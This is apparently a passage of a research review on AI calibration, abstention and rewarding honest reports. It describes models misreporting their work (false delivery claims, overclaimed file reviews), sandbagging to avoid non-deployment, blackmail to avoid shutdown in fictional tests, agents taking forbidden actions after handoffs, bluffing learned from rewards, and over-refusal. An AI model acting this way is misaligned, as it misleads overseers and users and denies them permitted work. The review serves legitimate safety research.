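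When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its average calibration improved but its discrimination did not. The model had shifted among a few confidence scores it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

Their remedy is a round of training beforehand. They sample 50 answers to each question and set a target confidence for each answer, halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model is then trained on equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. It learns to state low confidence on its mistakes, but it learns reasoning only from the right answers.

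Adding this step before training with the same reward cut the calibration error from 14.5 points to 8.6 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions. Wang and colleagues also trained models to state "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number, which is closer to a grade. The step helped less there, cutting the error from 17.7 to 15.9 on mathematics and from 24.1 to 20.3 on general questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus Brier score and also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

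### Whether the model follows the rule

A model that can estimate its own doubt reasonably well still has to compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three stages of training for each model. The prompts stated the scoring rule in the words Kalai and colleagues proposed. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average percentage of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained.

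| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that named the option to abstain raised the models' abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Making the threshold stricter, from 0.5 to 0.9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

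A model that follows the rule must decline more often as the threshold rises. These models did not, although the 91 percent figure alone might have suggested that they were cautiously following a demanding rule. Readers could easily misinterpret graded reports in the same way. If an agent qualifies nine reports in ten whether the buyer sets materiality at $1 million or $5 million, its instructions have probably prompted it to write "qualified", and the grade depends little on what the buyer considers important.

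Pessimism could explain the flat line. A model that thought it had less than an even chance on almost every question would be right to decline at all three thresholds. Moon accepts that the results with the "I abstain" line are largely consistent with this, but the pessimism would have been badly calibrated. When the models had to answer, a corrected estimate put their chance of being right above 0.5 on 46 percent of the questions, and they got 71 percent of those right, so they had declined far too many questions at the lowest threshold.

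The results without the line are harder to excuse. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 has no reason to answer it at 0.9, yet the models made such inconsistent choices on an average of 13.5 percent of the questions, and one model did this on 40 percent. The experiment cannot rule out that stating a different threshold changed a model's estimate of its own chances. Even so, all 12 models scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

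Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to judge this themselves. If the chance is 70 percent, a model following the rule answers at a threshold of 0.5 and declines at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

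Training only partly helped. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not in the training prompts, the model answered 17 percent of questions, fewer than the 31 percent it answered at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64 percent at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 to 93 percent, so whether it declined depended on wording unrelated to the evidence. Training on two thresholds worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure may be particular to OLMo.

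Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and a program returns the answer only if its corrected probability of being right exceeds *t*. The program returned answers to 46, 17 and 4 percent of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5, with little difference at the higher thresholds. But when the correction came from one set of trivia and the questions from another, the corrected probabilities could be wrong, and the program sometimes did worse than declining every question.

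### Larger models

Models of this size are much weaker than the ones people use for long tasks. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows their average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Declining every question would score zero. For the last column, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

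| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Simply stating the rule raised every model's score. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check. They had become more cautious but still answered many questions they should have left alone. Developers have since released stronger models, so the size of the shortfall may have changed, and the test is easy to repeat.

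Some large models err in the other direction and decline too often. Kumaran and colleagues also told their models to decline below a stated confidence. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that, when it was 80 percent confident, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only 46 percent. DeepSeek's corresponding threshold was about 76 percent, much closer to the 80 percent that the instruction implied. Gemma barely responded until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt. Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47 percent of the questions at a threshold of 10 percent. It should have declined none, because each question had four options and even a blind guess had a 25 percent chance of being right.

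Simply telling a model to admit uncertainty can also make it far too cautious. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini answered only 29 percent of the questions and Llama-3-8B only 0.2 percent. The researchers then made each model give its best guess on every question it had declined. GPT-5 mini had declined 88 percent of the questions it would have got wrong, but also more than half of those it would have got right.

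They got a better balance by asking the model for a confidence figure, listing some principles of honest communication and stating the payoffs as 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. Under Chow's rule, a model with those payoffs should answer only when its chance of being right is above 70 percent. GPT-5 mini then declined 64 percent of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81 percent of those it would have got right. For this model, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence until the same number remained worked slightly better. An evaluator could test graded reports in a similar way, by checking the work behind both clean and qualified reports to see whether the qualified ones contained more of the errors.

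### From short answers to long tasks

All of these studies use questions with one checkable answer, and none measures how confident a model is in the outcome of a task with hundreds of steps.

Some gaps can be detected without asking the model for a probability. If a contract will not open, the tool returns an error, which stays in the transcript. A program can list the files in the folder that the agent did not open. The value of those files and the buyer's thresholds then determine the grade. When agents leave such a gap out of their reports, better calibration will not correct the omission.

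Other gaps leave no error message. If a keyword search misses a clause because it is worded differently, the transcript still shows a successful search. A proof with one altered step can also look sound, and 225 passing tests may cover the code but not its delivery. In each case, the model has to judge that its evidence is weaker than it looks. The research on short answers is the most relevant here, and it gives little reason to rely on a model to do this unaided.

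The experiment with missing paragraphs comes closest to this situation, because the model had to notice that paragraphs were missing when nothing marked the gaps. But its reward depended only on the answer and the stated confidence, so the model did not need to identify what was missing.

Agents have an advantage over a model taking a quiz, which can only answer or decline. An agent in doubt can often open another file or run another test, as an auditor tries a different procedure before qualifying an opinion. Even a mediocre signal of doubt could help an agent decide where to look again, since a false alarm would add only a few steps.

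An agent can lose track of its doubts during a long task. Suppose it reads a blurred expiry date on a scanned contract as 2029, when it might be 2024, and enters 2029 in a spreadsheet. Two hundred steps later, it may be justifiably confident in its sums and see no reason to question the date. Its confidence figure for the final total would then be too high unless it had recorded the doubt beside the entry.

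Correcting an agent's confidence would also require finished tasks with known results. Moon tested the external threshold on OLMo 3. At a threshold of 0.75, the model did worse than if it had declined every question when the correction used 100 marked trivia questions, and slightly better when it used 200. Marking 200 trivia questions takes little time, but lawyers could need months to check 200 reviews of company contracts, and the correction might not carry over to a different kind of contract.

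## What rewards teach a model to qualify, and what rewards teach it to bluff?

A model that can recognise that its evidence is weak may still report its conclusions without qualification if its training rewarded such reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. If the grader cannot detect a gap in the work, admitting the gap will not raise the agent's score and may lower it.

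### When the grader checks only the result

*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an approved route and report accurately on the delivery. In two recorded attempts, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the system rejected the delivery. The agent then apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". It later got permission and delivered the clips in both attempts, and both earned full reward.

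The scoring program checked that the right clips had reached an approved place and that nothing else had changed, but it did not check the transcript. Another AI agent had written both the task and the scoring program. That agent had asked for an accurate report but did not make the reward depend on one.

A model can learn to lie when a false report scores higher than an honest one. A grader who reads only final reports will probably prefer a false "I reviewed all 40 contracts" to a true "I reviewed 31 of the 40". Equal scores do not in themselves teach a model to lie, because many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and treat those with the same score alike.

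*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers pressure to sound convincing as one explanation for the misleading reviews it measured. It cites Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), who found that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual to human raters without making them so, and Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it correct more often. The paper did not test whether this pressure caused the false reports in its own experiment. OpenAI, however, has said that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful.

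Another possible cause is that the training tasks were too easy. If a model always finishes the work it reports during training, doing the work and claiming to have done it are always rewarded together. The difference appears only later, when someone gives the model 519 files that are tedious to read in full.

Models can also learn to work out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They further trained copies of each version on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task over honesty, and for others they described the opposite. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a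 supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The model's honesty had come to depend far more on what it believed would earn a reward. These figures do not describe the released o3, which had further training, but they suggest that an agent could learn to qualify its reports when it expects graders to check them, and to stop when it doesn't.

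### What an honest verdict has to pay

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out how large the reward for honesty must be. Suppose a model has to decide whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a checker can run the program and confirm the answer. If it answers "correct", tests cannot confirm it, because a bug may lie in a case they do not cover. Rewarding "correct" therefore also rewards what Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff, which is giving that answer for a buggy program that passes its tests.

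Final reports have the same asymmetry. A lawyer can check in a minute that a particular contract has a change-of-control clause on page 12, but would have to read all 40 contracts to confirm that none of them has one.

Let *b* be the payment for the bluff and *r* the payment for an honest verdict with valid evidence. An honest attempt can fail, because the model may see that a program is buggy and still supply an input on which it works. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, they earn *pr* on average, while the bluff always earns *b*. Honesty pays better when

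*pr* > *b*, or equivalently *r*/*b* > 1/*p*

One model in the study, which worked on logic puzzles instead of programs, produced valid evidence in 66 percent of its attempts. Its reward for an honest verdict therefore had to be at least 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times its reward for a bluff. If the rewards were equal, an honest attempt would earn an average of 0.66 points for every point a bluff earned.

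The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If *k* of *n* answers are bluffs, a bluff scores (*b* − *pr*)(*n* − *k*)/*n* above the average, and an honest attempt scores (*pr* − *b*)*k*/*n* above it. The mix of answers changes the size of these differences but never their sign. The table shows them for a group of four bluffs and four honest attempts, with a success rate of 0.66 and 1 point for a bluff.

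| Payment for a proven honest verdict | Average for an honest attempt | Average for the group | Bluff compared with the group | Honest attempt compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.83 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.995 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| 2.0 | 1.32 | 1.16 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic puzzles, two programming models and school mathematics. In the puzzles, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. The researchers rewarded the answer "it follows" without requiring proof, so that it would stand in for "correct". They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest verdict in 20 percent or fewer of the cases that called for it.

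No run collapsed when *pr* was greater than *b*. When *pr* was well below *b*, the models gave honest verdicts in at most 3 percent of cases, yet they could still tell true cases from false ones. Before the training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to one puzzle model's internal activity. In ten collapsed versions of that model, the classifier still ranked a true case above a false one 92 to 99 percent of the time. Better calibration would not have helped these models, because they already had the information and the reward had taught them not to report it.

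### When honesty pays too much

Raising the reward for honesty has a drawback, because what a model learns on buggy programs spreads to correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover before training and predicted that both programming models would start to call correct programs incorrect once an honest attempt earned, on average, more than about 2.2 times as much reward as a bluff. They then trained each model once below that ratio and once above it. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model called correct.

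| Model | Before training | Honest attempts earn twice as much on average | Honest attempts earn three times as much on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80 | 79 | 45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74 | 78 | 52 |

At the higher rate, the models correctly identified 93 and 87 percent of the buggy programs. A developer who tracked only that figure would have thought the training had worked, although both models were wrong about roughly half of the good programs. An agent rewarded too heavily for finding exceptions could similarly qualify its reports on sound work.

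Spillover also happens in the other direction. Training on correct programs teaches the model to answer "correct", which at first makes it bluff more on buggy ones, even when honesty earns a slightly higher reward. When the researchers removed the correct programs from one run, the model called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy after ten training steps, compared with 26 percent when the training included both kinds. By step 30, however, it didn't call a single correct program correct. Anyone training agents to qualify their reports would need to include plenty of tasks where the right grade is clean.

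Chow's rule for when to decline applies to the mathematics test, where the model could safely answer "I don't know". Because the model was right about 70 percent of the time, guessing and declining had the same expected score when a wrong answer lost about 2.3 points. The model learned to decline almost everything when the penalty was 9, but kept answering when it was 3. A model can thus learn to give a disclaimer instead of doing the work if the disclaimer earns enough reward and nobody checks whether the evidence was really missing.

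### Paying generously first

The success rate *p* can rise during training. When *pr* is slightly below *b*, honest attempts become rarer with each step, but if the checker rewards only valid evidence, the remaining attempts also get better. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the decline in honest attempts. If the attempts improve fast enough, *pr* exceeds *b* before the model stops making them.

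To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery in some runs. The lottery rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward as the checker at the start but nothing extra for getting better. In nine matched pairs of runs that began below the line, honesty survived in five runs with a checker and in none with a lottery.

The result suggests rewarding honesty generously until the model becomes good at proving its verdicts, then reducing the reward. The researchers first trained the puzzle model with the 66 percent success rate by rewarding only verdicts with valid evidence, and its success rate rose to 77 percent. They then gave it 1 point for a bluff and 1.39 for a proven honest verdict. With those rewards, an honest attempt would have earned 0.92 points on average before the first round of training, less than a bluff. After that training, it earned 1.07.

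In three runs that started from this improved model, honesty never fell below 67 percent and ended between 78 and 82 percent. When the original model trained at the lower price from the start, its honesty fell to between 4 and 15 percent and recovered only to between 20 and 47 percent.

The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each run lasted at most 200 steps. Every programming result comes from a single run. Nobody knows whether the same numbers would hold for a large agent on open-ended work, where a human rater's preference for confident reports has no stated value. The underlying comparison should still be useful to developers, who can measure how often an agent's stated exceptions hold up when checked.

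Where a checker can confirm both verdicts, a simpler remedy is to reward only valid evidence. The puzzle models stayed at least 90 percent honest as long as they were trained this way. Developers can do the same for some of an agent's claims. A program can confirm "I opened all 40 files" from the transcript, but "I found nothing wrong in them" is harder to check.

### A separate reward for confessing

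OpenAI has tried leaving the task reward unchanged and adding a second report with its own reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. After the model answers, it is given a new prompt to write a confession. In it, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met and explains whether its answer met each one. It then lists any uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls.

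A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. If the model lost its task reward by confessing, training might teach it to cheat less, but it might instead teach it to hide the cheating better. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used the procedure in 25 percent of the training in its experiment with GPT-5.

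Although the judge can also make mistakes, Barak and colleagues argue that models should not simply learn to fool it, because admitting a fault is usually easier than hiding it. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. The model will learn the trick. When it is then asked to confess, a denial may also have a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge. But the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick, and the judge can confirm that much more easily than it could find the trick unaided. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, the model will get more reward on average by confessing than by denying.

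One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge often accepted the label. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. In one example, the model confessed that its sentences did not match the word counts it had labelled them with.

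The comparison resembles the one in *Honesty Is a Race*, with a confession backed by evidence replacing the proven "buggy" and a denial replacing "correct". Here the model has the unusual advantage of starting with the fault's location, so its honest attempts seldom fail.

### What confessions miss

That advantage disappears when the model has not detected its mistake. Barak and colleagues found that failures to confess were more likely when the model had misunderstood the task than when it had misbehaved on purpose. This is reassuring because it suggests that the model is less often concealing misconduct deliberately, but users still don't learn about the mistake. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done" would probably have stated just as confidently in a confession that it had completed the task correctly.

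The researchers later compared confessions from the trained and untrained versions of the model in situations unlike those in training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to name the objective it had failed and say that the misbehaviour was why. The untrained version more often discussed the behaviour but claimed to be unsure whether it had happened. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference to its confessions.

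Confessions got worse in one test, on *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, so it gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it still often admitted that the answers were wrong but left out that it was trying to stay under the limit. Most of these cases were borderline. But an auditor has to give the reasons for a qualification, and the reason mattered most here, because a developer who read only about the wrong answers might conclude that the model needed more training in the subject.

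Critics' more basic objection to the method is that a judge can easily check a confession that points to a fault, but to catch a false "everything is fine" it would have to find the flaw without help. If it could do that reliably, nobody would need the confession. A model could also admit a few small faults to satisfy the judge and leave out a large one.

Suppose an agent has subtly distorted a measurement. Denying it has a 99 percent chance of getting past the judge, while explaining it honestly has a 95 percent chance, because the judge may misunderstand the explanation and mark it as inaccurate. The agent then gets more reward on average by denying the fault, even if the designers meant to reward honesty. The danger is greatest for flaws that users are least able to find themselves.

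Barak and colleagues' argument depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward, not on the judge being impossible to fool. They expect this to hold best for serious and deliberate misbehaviour, where the model has plenty of evidence to offer. A model that cannot predict what the judge will notice also takes a risk whenever it hides something. A stronger judge or a heavy penalty for leaving out a serious fault would increase that risk. The argument would hold only as long as the model was unsure what it could get away with.

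It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. GPT-5 confessed fairly well before any special training, and the ML Safety Newsletter reports that all the observed failures to confess came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment. Training may have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest, though more thorough confessions would still help someone relying on them.

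### Learning to admit small mistakes

Another method needs far fewer resources and starts with ordinary factual errors. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model admits the error if there was one. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, including the wrong answers, so that it would learn to admit mistakes it had actually made.

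They then gave the model long tasks, each with a second aim, and told it to keep that aim confidential. In one, it tutored a user while trying to get them to open a suspicious link. In another, it booked flights for a group of visitors and chose only American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper. After each task, an interrogator asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

The original model always denied having a hidden aim, so it scored 0 on a measure that combines the share of hidden aims the questioning caught with the share of admissions that were true. The trained model admitted its hidden aims consistently enough to score 0.98 out of 1, and it almost never confessed to one when it had none. When the interrogator asked for details, the model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of them, depending on the task.

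This is a striking amount of carry-over from school questions to concealed aims in tasks of up to 150 turns. But the model only had to repeat an instruction that was still in its context. Li and colleagues point out that the questioning revealed what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. An agent reporting on an incomplete review has to reconstruct what it did, notice what is missing, and mention the gap unprompted, because a user who trusts the report will not ask about it.

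### Whether the training carries over

OpenAI's experience after o3 shows how hard it is to tell from a remedy's training tasks whether it will work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* recounts that the company tried to reduce false claims like o3's by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. In OverclaimBench, the set of file reviews described earlier, the three GPT-5.6 models released after that work misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews and falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent.

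The remedy may still have done some good. No one has published results for GPT-5.6 without it, and false claims might have been even more common. But training a model to say that a task is impossible, which reflects badly on the task, gives it little practice at admitting that it skipped 200 files it could have read.

Developers could train agents to report their work accurately by giving them long but feasible tasks, recording which files they open, and rewarding reports that match the record. The same approach would work for missing evidence. A trainer who locked nine of 40 contracts, for example, would know which gaps an honest report should disclose. It is harder to know whether the agent would then report gaps that nobody had planted.

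Some evidence suggests that training on a narrow set of cases is not enough. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to stop Anthropic's models from choosing harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training the models on cases close to the test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well generalized further.

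Those tests measured harmful choices, but an agent that would never blackmail anyone may still write "all files reviewed" after reading half of them. A fair test of training agents to write graded reports must therefore use kinds of gaps that the training didn't include, and count unnecessary qualifications as well as missing ones.

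## How do people and other agents respond when an AI qualifies its conclusion?

Suppose a manager receives 100 reports from an agent, 10 of which contain a serious error, and has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would catch about two errors. A warning that made the manager uneasy about every report might lead them to check 40 and catch about four. A grade that marked the weak reports might let them catch eight while checking only 20. Both a warning and a grade can lower trust, but a grade is useful only if it lowers trust in the reports that are more likely to contain errors.

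### Doubt in the AI's own words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time, and everyone could search the web. In one group, half the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). In another, half expressed it impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

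First-person expressions of doubt by the AI lowered people's agreement with it from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI got 74.2 percent of answers right.

The expressions of doubt helped, but people could not have used them to tell which answers were wrong, because the researchers had attached them to right and wrong answers at random. People in the first-person group were also almost as accurate on answers without doubt (73.6 percent) as on answers with it (75.7 percent). They seem to have become more careful in general, which helped because the AI was wrong so often. The table shows how often people reached the right answer.

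| Wording of the doubt | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

First-person doubt lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, doubt expressed at random would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 26 percent of the time (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4)). For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43 percent. These differences come from an exploratory analysis and are uncertain, but they show why a result from an unreliable AI may not apply to a reliable one. If an agent is wrong one time in ten, doubt expressed at random could make its users less accurate.

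First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave it out.

The exact wording of a qualification strongly affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52 percent of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". An agent that chose its own phrases could easily change a user's decision without meaning to. This is a good reason to give each grade fixed wording, whatever grades are used.

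### Doubt that tracks the AI's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people could tell from an AI's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers from one of three models, the newest a version of GPT-4o. The models' internal confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

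Other participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which a grade needs to help them do.

However, it did not help people choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time. They lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. A buyer who learns only that the agent is unsure may be just as stuck as these participants, because the buyer wouldn't know to ask for the passwords to the nine unread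 contracts.

Showing uncertainty in more detail can also discourage people from checking an AI's answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw either no measure of uncertainty, a single score for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each step of the reasoning, or shading on the uncertain words.

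None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed people's accuracy, which was 65.7 percent without a display and between 61.7 and 64.8 percent with one. People who saw the diagram searched the web less and opened the AI's links on 31.8 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent for people who saw no display. Perhaps the diagram looked so thorough that checking seemed unnecessary. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often.

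The single score is the closest of these to a grade. People who saw it agreed with 77 percent of the right answers and 55 percent of the wrong ones, while people who saw no score agreed with 83 percent of the right answers and 52 percent of the wrong ones. The score may have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference could easily be chance. The model generated the scores itself, and such scores tend to be too high, so more accurate ones might have worked better.

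Other recent results are also discouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but their average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and with no explanation. The quality of an explanation may matter more than its presence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people's decisions to switch answers depended substantially on how good the explanation was, and the AI's confidence did not strongly predict them.

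### High and low confidence labels

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing fixed categories. The researchers showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Some screenshots were labelled high or low confidence, while others expressed confidence as a percentage or in the wording of the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

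People rated the answers' accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. For a disclaimer to be useful, an agent's user would need to react much more strongly than that. Participants' trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages. They only rated the chatbot and did not have to act on its answer, so the experiment cannot show whether a label would lead anyone to check the answer.

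Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Users could misread a clean grade in the same way, so the report would have to define it.

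### When most reports carry a warning

Every major chatbot already tells its users that it can make mistakes. As Villavicencio and colleagues point out, users often accept wrong answers anyway.

One reason is that a constant warning carries little information. Suppose an agent writes 200 reports a day, 20 of them seriously flawed. If it qualifies 30 reports, including 15 of the flawed ones, a manager who checks a qualified report will find a serious flaw half the time. If it instead qualifies 180, including 19 of the flawed ones, the manager will find one about 11 percent of the time, barely more than the 10 percent from picking reports at random. The agent would flag four more flawed reports, but a busy manager could reasonably ignore its warnings. Readers of English council accounts faced a similar problem when disclaimers became routine.

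People may also stop noticing accurate warnings. Doctors override most drug-safety alerts from prescribing software, and they can miss an important alert among the trivial ones. The experiments with AI answers were too short to measure this effect. Kim and colleagues used eight questions per person, as did Villavicencio and colleagues, and Warren and colleagues used one. The extra care that Kim and colleagues observed might fade after a month of daily use.

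Readers may also decide that the warnings are not meant for them. A few participants in Kim and colleagues' study thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid liability or to seem more human. A materiality threshold would limit this problem because small gaps would not change the grade.

### How qualifications disappear between agents

A person may never see the agent's own words, because another model often summarises them first. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the originals, for example because the summary dropped a number, restated a past result as a present-tense fact or turned a finding into a recommendation.

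A broad conclusion of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries of full articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Claude models did much better, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. All ten models are now old, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. But the same tendency would turn "I found no change-of-control clause in the 31 contracts I read" into "The contracts contain no change-of-control clause".

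The risk is greater when agents delegate, because a lead agent may pass on subagents' claims without checking them, a problem Anthropic has acknowledged in Claude Opus 5. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the general problem *confidence laundering*. For example, an agent that hesitates between two readings of a contract passes on only the one it chose, and the next agent treats that reading as settled.

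A warning can also be passed on in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks. In one, an agent had to send a summary of a supplier's security before a deadline, but the required security approval was missing. A reviewing model correctly identified the obstacle, a model wrote a handoff note, and another model acted on the note without seeing the full policy. Some notes still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

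When the note stated the obstacle directly, the last model never took the forbidden action. After an ordinary handoff, it took that action 54.2 percent of the time. The worst summaries, which simulated several handoffs, raised the rate to 83.3 percent.

### What a machine-readable grade could preserve

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 handoff notes, most of them damaged, by adding up to four standard fields. The fields recorded that the agent must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what the agent could safely do meanwhile. The researchers ran each note twice.

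| Fields added to the note | Model recognised the obstacle | Model took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
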